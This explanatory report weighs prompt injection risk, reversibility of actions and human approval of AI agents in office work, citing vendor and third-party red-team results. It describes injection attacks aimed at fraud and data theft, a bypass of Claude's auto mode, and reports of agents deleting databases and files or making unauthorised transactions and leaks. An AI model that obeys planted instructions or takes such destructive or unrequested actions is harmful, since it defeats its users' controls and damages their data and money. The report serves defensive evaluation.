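Fable 5.1's coding result is surprisingly poor for a newer model, but it mostly reflects the performance of an older one, Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks Fable from some cybersecurity work, and Opus 4.8 answers the requests that trigger the block. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so a safeguard against misuse by the user made the system easier for an outsider to hijack. Office tasks should trigger the block less often, but even in the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful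 attacks were against a fallback model.

The attacker's strength affects the success rate even more than the fallback model does. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its automated attacker for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. Without safeguards, its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93%, up from 2.68%. Against Fable 5.1 it was 56.87%, again entirely through the fallback model. Scanning reduced these rates to 18.21% and 12.80%. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive stress test because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely have either advantage. Still, the test shows that strong attacks on Opus 5 exist, despite its low first result.

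Mislabelled settings can also distort the figures. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason first. Correcting this raised Opus 5's desktop rate without reasoning or safeguards from 0.39% to 3.57%. A firm that turns reasoning off to save time or money may therefore lose some protection.

These rates are for Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A firm shouldn't assume that the newer model will have the same rates.

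### Comparisons between vendors

Vendors' figures are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported prompt injection results for only one setting, connectors to other services, and only for attacks OpenAI already knew. It gave a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of a rate of successful attacks.

Gray Swan's benchmark tests several vendors' models against the same attacks. Gray Swan built it with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and with AI developers including Anthropic, which publishes the results in its system cards. The attacks come from public competitions, and each has worked on several models. A successful attack would cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. The version Anthropic reported in July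 had 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder. On a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If a firm's agents met 100 attacks of this quality a month, one would succeed against Opus 5 about every five months, and about three a month would succeed against Sol. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to injection, so extra protection doesn't explain Opus 5's lower rate. The other models ran on their public services, which may have had such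 safeguards.

By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.8% for Opus 5, more than double its July figure, 6.5% for Fable 5, and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The best model from another vendor, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most others scored between 24% and 53%. The Claude models still had lower rates than other vendors' models, but the increase for Opus 5 shows that these percentages depend on which attacks are tested.

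Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts, on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July. Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios. The attacks aimed, for example, to commit financial fraud or steal login details.

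| Model and permission setting | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

Auto mode and Auto-review are the two vendors' systems for checking actions without asking the user each time. The other settings remove those checks. Sol's rate fell by more than two thirds with Auto-review, while Claude's was already near zero without the checks, so most of the difference between the vendors seems to come from the models.

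These results call for caution. Anthropic paid for the test and published it to promote its own product. Trajectory Labs gave both systems the same browser connection, which made the comparison fairer but left out the safeguards built into each vendor's Chrome extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. A system could also score zero on 72 scenarios by chance. If about 4% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 72 would include none of them about one time in 20.

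Johann Rehberger, a respected specialist in prompt injection, soon found an attack on auto mode that the test had missed (Willison, 27 August 2026). He says it works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

### Is the screen still the weak point?

Claude is no longer far more exposed in graphical tasks than in coding, as it was in February 2026. Attackers then eventually broke Opus 4.6 in what appear to be 11 of 14 graphical scenarios, but never in the coding test. In September, they broke Opus 5 in one of 14 graphical scenarios and 27 of 40 coding ones. These results don't show that graphical interfaces are safer than text, because the two tests used different scenarios and separately trained attackers, and an older fallback model served more than half of Opus 5's coding requests.

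In Gray Swan's benchmark, however, graphical work appeared the most exposed. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in graphical work, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, which is the closest of the three to an office agent working through APIs. But only five attacks succeeded in more than 7,000 runs, and at least one of those was in coding, so the higher rate for graphical work is based on at most four successes.

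Other vendors' models may still have a wider gap between interfaces. In the Trajectory Labs test, OpenAI's models followed planted instructions more often when they worked through browser screenshots than when tools returned text. A firm that uses one of these models should test the two interfaces separately.

Even if attacks succeeded at the same rate in each mode, the modes wouldn't be equally exposed. An agent that calls a finance system's API might read one outside email per task. An AI that does the same job in a browser may also read advertisements, comments and pop-ups on every page it visits. This extra content gives attackers more chances, and an attacker who succeeds gets whatever access the clerk has.

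### Training, scanning and fixed plans

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Developers therefore combine several defences, and each works differently across the modes.

Training makes the model less likely to obey planted text. The success rate of browser attacks fell from 31.5% on Opus 4.8 to 3.7% on Opus 5 with no safeguards in place, so the improvement must come from the model. Training also protects every mode, including an assistant with no actions to check. It is weaker against new attacks, because developers train against the ones they know. The attacks in Anthropic's browser test were originally tuned to Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tuned new ones to the current model would probably do better.

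Scanning for planted instructions catches some that the model would miss. In Anthropic's products, a separate check looks at web pages, files and tool results before Claude acts on them. If something resembles an injection, the software adds a warning to the text Claude receives. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's similar approach, which uses Prompt Shields and a technique called spotlighting that sets untrusted text apart so the model can tell it from instructions.

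Scanning has tended to help less in computer-use mode. With Fable 5, it cut successful attacks by 75% in coding but by 23% on the graphical desktop, probably because the scanner has to find the planted words in a picture of the whole page. The better protection for computer use may be the second layer in auto mode, which checks outgoing actions instead of incoming content. Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat both layers independently. That is true of an attack that looks suspicious at only one of the two points, but a request disguised as ordinary work, such as a routine change of bank details, might pass both.

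A third defence is to fix the plan before the AI reads anything an outsider could have written. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere built a system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. For the supplier's email, it might work like this:

1. One model reads only the clerk's request and writes a plan: find the supplier, take the account number from the email, and submit the change for approval.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the account number.
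3. Ordinary software puts the number into the plan and runs it.

Planted text can mislead the second model about the account number, but it can't add a step that forwards contracts or pays another supplier. The main advantage of this protection over training and scanning is that it doesn't depend on any model recognising the attack. But if the email is fraudulent, the plan will still submit the thief's account number, so the firm still needs to ring the supplier to check it.

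Fixed plans suit agentic mode best, because API operations have names that a plan can list. They work poorly when the next step depends on the content, as when the clerk says only "deal with this email". Screen work almost always has this problem. The AI can't know where to click until it has seen the page, and the screenshot that shows the "Save" button may also show text from an attacker. A firm can still set limits beforehand, such as one portal, one supplier and one field, and have software block everything else. But that software must identify which supplier's record is open, and in an old portal the screenshot may be its only source for that.

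## Which mistakes can be undone, and how does that depend on the mode?

No defence blocks every wrong action, so a firm also needs to know which ones it can undo. *Reversibility* is how fully, how fast and at what cost someone can restore the state that existed before an action. It can differ widely between actions that look alike in a log. Correcting a supplier's account number on Tuesday may take a clerk ten seconds, while recovering £18,400 from a thief on Saturday may be impossible.

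### From exact restoration to no repair

Sometimes a firm can restore exactly what it had. Programmers do this with version control, which keeps earlier versions of their files, and IT departments do it with snapshots, which are complete copies of a disk or database at one moment. More often in office work, the firm has to take a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund or a corrected entry in the accounts. The mistake and the correction both stay on the record. Some repairs are only partial, and the firm recovers some of what it lost. Other actions can't be repaired at all, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, who will still know what they read even if they agree to delete it.

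Handling the supplier's email could lead to any of these:

| Repair | What the AI did | What the firm can do | What ends the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact restoration | Changed the number on the supplier's record | Restore the old number from the change history | Friday's payment uses the new number |
| Compensating action | Paid the genuine supplier twice | Ask for £18,400 back or deduct it from the next invoice | The supplier goes out of business |
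| Partial repair | Paid the thief | Ask the bank to freeze what is left in the account | The thief moves the rest |
| No repair | Emailed the supplier's contract to the thief | Warn the supplier | The thief reads the email |

A duplicate payment to a supplier and a payment to a thief can involve the same tool call with a different account number. The supplier returns the money to keep a customer, but the thief has no such reason to return it.

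One reversibility label on a payment tool can't be right for payments to both the supplier and the thief. This complicates an otherwise sensible proposal. tianpan.co's *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (2026), an engineering blog post, recommends labelling every tool by how reversible its actions are. tianpan.co's *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026) adds that each level of reversibility needs its own control, because a firm that treats all actions alike will put too many checks on actions that are easy to undo or too few on those that aren't. The firm should probably also look at the inputs, and treat a payment as irreversible if, for example, the recipient's account number changed in the last 30 days.

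### How long the chance lasts

Repair usually gets harder with time. If the firm pays the thief at 10:00 and rings its bank at 11:00, all the money may still be in the account. By the next day it has probably gone. An undo therefore helps only if:

*time to notice + time to act < time until the chance ends*

Railway now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion. That is long enough for a missing database, because customers complain within hours, but it would help little with a wrong account number, which the firm may discover only when the real supplier asks about its unpaid invoice. Some mistakes stay hidden much longer, such as the false homicide tip that Anthropic found in its logs after 72 days.

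A firm can improve its chances of undoing a mistake by lengthening the window for reversing it or, often more cheaply, by noticing it sooner. For instance, it could automatically write to a supplier's existing contact address whenever someone changes the supplier's bank details. If the change was fraudulent, the supplier would probably object before Friday.

### What each mode offers

In assistant mode, the clerk can simply delete a bad draft because it hasn't changed anything yet. Once the clerk saves the wrong number or sends the wrong email, the mistake is no easier to undo than if the AI had made it. An assistant can also leak data directly, as Copilot could in the EchoLeak attack, without first producing a draft that the clerk could delete.

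In agentic mode, the options depend on what the API's developers built. Some APIs have a dry run, which reports what a call would do without doing it. A dry run in the finance system might show that the call would change the account number on supplier 4471's record, so the agent or a reviewer could catch a call meant for 4417. Others support transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent changed the account number but then failed to schedule the payment, the system would discard the account number change. With soft deletion, the system hides a deleted record and erases it only after a set period.

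Transactions normally work within one system, so they couldn't have helped the traveller whose agent booked a flight with one company and a hotel with another. Not every API has these features either. Railway's API had no undo for deletions when PocketOS's agent used it, but Railway's dashboard did, so working through the screen was safer in that respect.

Mistakes are usually harder to undo when the AI works through the screen, though, because it has only the undo functions that the application's designer thought people would need. In the supplier portal, Ctrl+Z may reverse typing in a field but not a click on "Save". Some email programs let the sender cancel a message for a few seconds, but an AI that takes its next screenshot ten seconds later may never see the cancel button. If the portal keeps no history, the only record of the old account number may be a screenshot from before the change.

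An undo button may also leave a mistake's effects elsewhere in place. The first tianpan.co post gives the example of an agent that overwrites a field in a customer database. By the time anyone notices, other systems may have used the wrong value to assign the customer to a sales territory or calculate statistics, and restoring the field doesn't correct those results. Similarly, the firm could correct the account number in the portal on Thursday, but the payment system may have copied the wrong one on Wednesday night.

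The interfaces differ most when there are many mistakes to reverse. Suppose an AI has changed 1,000 supplier records and the firm wants to restore them all. With an API and a log of the old values, a short script can do this in minutes. In a portal where each change takes 12 inputs, someone has to make another 12,000 inputs or trust the AI that made the mistakes to do so.

### How many real actions are irreversible?

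The best available figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that thousands of customers' agents made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call in context and classified it.

According to Claude, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% involved a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer.

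That is reassuring, but 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a run of 50 calls would have a 33% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰).

Irreversible calls are almost certainly not spread evenly across runs. An agent that edits program files may make hundreds of calls without an irreversible one, while an agent that answers customers makes one with every email it sends. If 1,000 runs of 50 calls each included 400 irreversible calls spread at random, about 331 runs would contain at least one. If all 400 came from 40 runs that each sent ten emails, only 4% of runs would be affected, but every one of them would need close attention.

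The sample also contains much more programming than a typical office does. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Agents that make many calls per task, such as repeated file edits, also have more weight in the sample than agents that make only a few. If all 8,000 irreversible calls came from a field with 2% of the total, 40% of that field's calls would be irreversible. A finance department therefore can't assume that the 0.8% rate applies to its own agents.

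The figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement was also less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. The three headline percentages are separate averages, so they can't be used to work out how many of the 8,000 irreversible calls had human involvement or a safeguard.

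Anthropic also couldn't link the calls into sessions, so Claude judged each one without the full sequence. Harm can build up over a series of calls that each look reversible. Suppose the supplier portal keeps only the current and previous values of each field. The AI enters the wrong account number with a typo, then fixes the typo but still has the wrong account. The firm could have restored the original number after the first change. After the second, the portal holds only the two wrong numbers.

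Money can disappear in the same way. One group of calls in the study consisted of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit. These calls scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. One small trade may well deserve a low score, but a hundred bad ones in a row could be expensive. (Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.)

### Staging, delays and checkpoints

Firms can make more actions reversible by changing where and when they take effect. One way is *staging*, in which the AI works on a separate copy and someone later moves the result into the live system. An early version of OpenAI's Codex, a programming agent, worked without internet access in an isolated container that held a copy of the user's code. The user inspected the changes before proposing them for the main version. If Codex ruined the copy, the user could throw it away. OpenAI noted that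 with network access, the agent could mistakenly destroy data in a remote database, which throwing away the container wouldn't restore.

A finance system could do something similar by holding changes in a queue. The agent would submit the supplier's new account number, and the live record would keep the old one until a clerk had phoned the supplier to check it.

*Delayed sending* holds an email or a payment for a while before releasing it. This moves the commit point later without making the action reversible, so it helps only if someone or something checks the queue in the meantime. A ten-minute delay on outgoing email gives a clerk time to stop an obviously misdirected contract during working hours, but it doesn't help at three in the morning if nobody is at work.

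A *checkpoint* is a saved state that the firm can return to. Restoring it brings back that state exactly, but also undoes everything other people have done since. If the agent damages the supplier records at 16:00 and the last checkpoint was at noon, restoring it also removes four hours of colleagues' entries. The firm must keep the errors, lose the afternoon's work, or sort out which changes belong to whom. More frequent checkpoints reduce the loss, but they take time and storage.

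These methods also affect how freely an agent should experiment. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, recommend that agents explore an unfamiliar system with low-stakes actions before taking consequential ones, and treat errors as information. That advice works inside a container or for looking up records, but tianpan.co's second post describes letting an agent try things as a coding habit that doesn't suit the wider world. If an experiment with a payment fails, the firm loses the money, whereas a failed test only delays a programmer by a few seconds.

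### Copying a live desktop

Checkpoints are particularly hard to create in computer-use mode because the relevant state is scattered across open windows, browser sessions, unsaved documents and the memory of running programs. An ordinary desktop also doesn't separate actions the AI is trying out from those it means to keep.

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the AI's work separate from the user's by copying the whole desktop. Before the AI starts, the system records the desktop's current state and makes a copy for the AI to work in, while the user keeps the original. It can make more copies so that the AI can try several approaches at once. If an attempt goes wrong, the system returns that copy to an earlier state or discards it. If an attempt succeeds, the system merges the result into the user's desktop. If the user has changed the same files in the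 meantime, it can ask a person to resolve the conflict.

Copying several gigabytes of memory each time would be too slow, so TClone lets the copy and the original share memory until one of them changes something, then duplicates only the affected piece. It also writes the permanent backup in the background so the AI doesn't have to wait.

Huang and colleagues tested TClone on two benchmarks with about 600 tasks. They compared it with KVM, which copies an entire virtual machine, and CRIU, which saves running programs to disk and restores them. With the older methods, copying took so long that the AI model accounted for less than half of the running time. TClone completed tasks up to 1.9 times as fast as KVM and 1.5 times as fast as CRIU. It made 16 copies in about 10 seconds using about 9 GB of memory, while CRIU took more than 50 seconds and used 14 GB.

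These results suggest that saving the desktop is fast enough, and uses little enough memory, for a firm to do it before every risky step. The tests didn't measure how much damage the saved copies prevented. The prototype also relies on a modified Linux kernel, so a firm whose staff use Windows can't install it as it is.

More fundamentally, TClone can't undo an email, a payment or anything else outside the desktop. Suppose the AI, working in a copy, enters the thief's account number in the supplier portal and clicks "Save". The portal runs on another company's server, so the change takes effect outside the copy. If TClone then rolls the copy back, the browser may show the old number again while the portal still holds the new one, and anyone who trusts that page will think nothing happened.

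Huang and colleagues recognise this limit. TClone closes outside connections when it makes a copy, and they propose restricting the copy's network access, delaying external actions or requiring approval for them. This works well for a spreadsheet on the clerk's own machine but is much less useful for the supplier portal, because the AI can't search for the supplier without a connection. TClone is therefore least useful for work on other companies' websites, which is one of the main reasons firms use computer-use mode.

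TClone can also limit what each copy can read, which matters because disclosed information can't be made private again. A browser task rarely needs the user's private folders or stored login keys, so the copy can be made without access to them.

### Can models undo their own changes?

Programming agents often share files with a person who keeps editing them. In tests, OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

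OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports four models' scores for avoiding destructive actions and for reverting their own changes after long sessions without damaging the user's work. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Reverted its changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
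| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Avoiding damage and undoing changes are evidently different skills. GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions, but it almost never reverted changes perfectly. GPT-5.5 was far better at reverting, after OpenAI trained for it, but still failed about half the time. It scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work, so an attempted undo can also cause new damage. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so a typical undo request should go better. Still, a firm that finds a mistake should probably restore the record from its history, if it has one, before asking the agent to fix it.

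OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tests whether models avoid overwriting the user's changes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83. When the model also had to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44, so about half of the runs that preserved the user's changes failed the task. A high avoidance score may partly reflect runs in which the model never got far enough to overwrite anything.

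Users began to report deletions by Sol in July 2026, shortly after its release. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) mentions two people who posted such reports. A Brazilian developer wrote that Sol had deleted his production database, and the investor Matt Shumer wrote that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. These are the users' own accounts, but they fit OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post on the deletions, quotes OpenAI's rates of destructive behaviour in simulated internal use, which were 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are low, but with enough users some will still lose databases.

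The newer GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions in OpenAI's test of workplace software. Its remaining failures were mostly unauthorised transactions and data leaks. If this pattern holds in real work, backups will become less useful against the mistakes models still make, because a backup can't reverse a payment or recall a leaked file.

### The lost television series

A Swedish reality show lost an entire season, and in October 2026 news sites around the world reported that an AI agent had deleted it. The evidence that an AI caused the loss is weak.

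The show was the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, which Mastiff produced for the broadcaster TV4. The edited episodes disappeared about five weeks before the premiere on 22 November. On 14 October, the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the episodes. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeats the newspaper's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost.

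TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, at first told *Aftonbladet* that the cause was unclear, but denied that an AI agent had acted independently. According to Gil, TV4 later said it had investigated and found that the cause was "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports a finding of human error, with no AI involved. But the original story kept circulating. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation under the headline but blames an AI agent in the body of the article.

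An investigation by a named broadcaster is better evidence than anonymous sources, although TV4 and Mastiff might both prefer a mundane explanation to an embarrassing one. The case shouldn't count as an AI incident unless someone publishes server logs that show otherwise.

The backup failure is much better established, because TV4 confirmed it. Lindqvist called it the big problem, since the production team had to edit every episode again from the surviving raw material. TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. With a working backup, Mastiff could have restored the edited episodes exactly, whoever or whatever had deleted them. Instead, the repair was partial and took months.

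Mastiff presumably thought it had a backup. A firm can't be sure its backup works until it has restored something from it, so before letting an agent change supplier records, the firm should restore last night's backup to a test system and compare the restored records with the live ones.

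## How well do people catch errors when asked to approve each action?

Someone or something has to stop irreversible mistakes before they take effect. Many AI products leave this to the user by asking them to approve or reject an action. This protects a firm only if the user can tell a bad request from a good one and keeps checking after seeing dozens of harmless ones.

### Four ways to supervise an AI

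With *step approval*, a person accepts or rejects each action just before it runs. With *plan approval*, the AI sets out its plan and the person approves all of it at once. In *live watching*, the AI works without asking for approval while a person watches and can interrupt. In *review after the fact*, the person checks the finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes software developers setting limits before agents started, planning with them, watching them and reviewing their work.

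How practical each kind is depends on the mode:

| | Assistant | Agentic | Computer-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step approval | Unnecessary, because the clerk carries out each step | Practical for selected API operations | Too slow for every click, but possible before "Save" |
| Plan approval | Rarely needed | Practical if the steps are known in advance | Only in outline, because the AI hasn't seen the pages yet |
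| Live watching | The clerk sees each draft anyway | Difficult, because calls run quickly and out of sight | Easy to follow, but takes up the clerk's time |
| Review after the fact | The clerk reviews the draft before acting on it | From the log of calls | From screenshots or the portal's own history |

Approving one plan is less work than approving ten steps, but a reviewer can miss a mistake in the plan. A busy clerk, for instance, may not notice that it leaves out the phone call to the supplier. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on reviewing coding agents' plans, notes that a list of steps doesn't show which ones rest on guesses. It also cites research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust.

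### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in a person's attention when they have to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Anthropic published an experiment on this effect in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve each action.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in which they answered Claude Code's permission prompts in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

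The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

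The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but those who got through 50 prompts may instead have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

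### Would people do better in their own work?

Developers whose own databases are at risk might read commands more carefully than the testers did, because they have more to lose. The code wasn't the testers' own, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

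Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to dismiss for that reason, but neither figure includes harmless commands blocked by mistake, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use, where people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because careful reviewers could approve as many prompts as careless ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous prompt and no others would approve 99.9%.

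Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign of closer scrutiny, and it may be, but people also reject plans because they prefer another approach. In HULA, another coding tool, engineers approved 82% of plans, according to *Waypoint*. Neither rate measures how many bad plans people caught.

Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

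*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, which is not a reliable difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). Training developers on past incidents may therefore not be enough to make them review actions closely, though the survey doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people less careful.

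### A more favourable experiment

People did much better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

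The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions while allowing 94.1% of the required ones. Several differences from Anthropic's experiment may explain the higher blocking rate. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, so people often had reason to look closely. People answered only 18 prompts, which took less than two and a half minutes in total. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient, amount or data involved, whereas even a programmer can find a shell command hard to read.

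The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, either. Nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad of it. Neither 13.6% nor 59.6% is a reliable estimate of how many wrong payments a finance department's clerks would catch. But even in the more favourable experiment, people failed to stop about 40% of the unrequested actions.

Yan also tested two ways of showing people fewer prompts. In one group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Users approved those seven 46.1% of the time. In another group, people first wrote their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved 66.8% of the actions beyond the task that these rules sent to them.

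Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected. The comparison isn't perfect, because Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment. But it suggests caution about the common advice to reserve approval for risky actions. Doing so saves time and may reduce fatigue over a long day, but people don't automatically examine 10 prompts more carefully than 18.

### Do experienced users supervise better or just less?

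Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval by default, shows how supervision changes with practice. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median is about 45 seconds.)

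Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise more effectively because they intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each harmless step. Results from Anthropic's own staff fit this view. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

But the figures could also mean that experienced users supervise less. The Decoder noted that these users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. They still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions are therefore ordinary steering and don't show that users are watching for dangerous actions.

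The drop in human involvement with customers' agents, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, can be read in the same two ways. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical on long tasks, and that experienced users may account for more of the complex work. Both explanations are plausible, but people may also be checking least where mistakes are hardest to see. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't make up for it with more safeguards.

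Anthropic counted approvals and interruptions, not the errors each group caught or missed, so its data can't show which interpretation is right. Programmers' habits also may not work in a finance department, where mistakes often cause no visible failure to prompt an interruption.

### Confirmations and watch mode

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, relied heavily on asking users to confirm actions. OpenAI first tested the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected use. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes, but the other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

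OpenAI then trained Operator to ask before finalising such actions. Its *recall*, the share of cases where it asked when it should have, was 92% on 607 test tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a recall of 91.0% for Operator's successor in July 2025, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. Among critical actions, recall was 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for financial transactions and permission changes.

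These are good results, but they measure whether the model asks, not whether the person gives the right answer:

*Share of errors stopped = share the model asks about × share the person catches when asked*

At a recall of 92%, a user who catches every error they are asked to confirm would stop 92% of all errors. A user who catches 60% of the errors they are asked to confirm would stop 55%, and one who does as badly as Anthropic's testers would stop about 13%. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, which seems to assume that users catch nearly every error they are asked to confirm.

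Operator and ChatGPT agent also used *watch mode* on sensitive sites such as email. It paused the AI when the user became inactive or left the page, which ensured that someone was present but not that they were paying attention.

Current products differ in how much they rely on user approval. OpenAI still relies on confirmations, and its help page *ChatGPT agent* lists them for high-impact actions, along with watch mode on certain sites. Anthropic has moved away from asking users. In late October 2026, it began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, the classifier reviews each action. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

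### How well people supervise an AI on a screen

The few studies of this are small, and the earliest suggest that supervision helps but is tiring. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised an agent in a set-up like watch mode while it used websites with manipulative designs, such as settings that assume the user's consent. The agent avoided more of these traps with supervision than without it. But supervising also increased people's mental load and narrowed their attention, so they could miss things elsewhere on the page.

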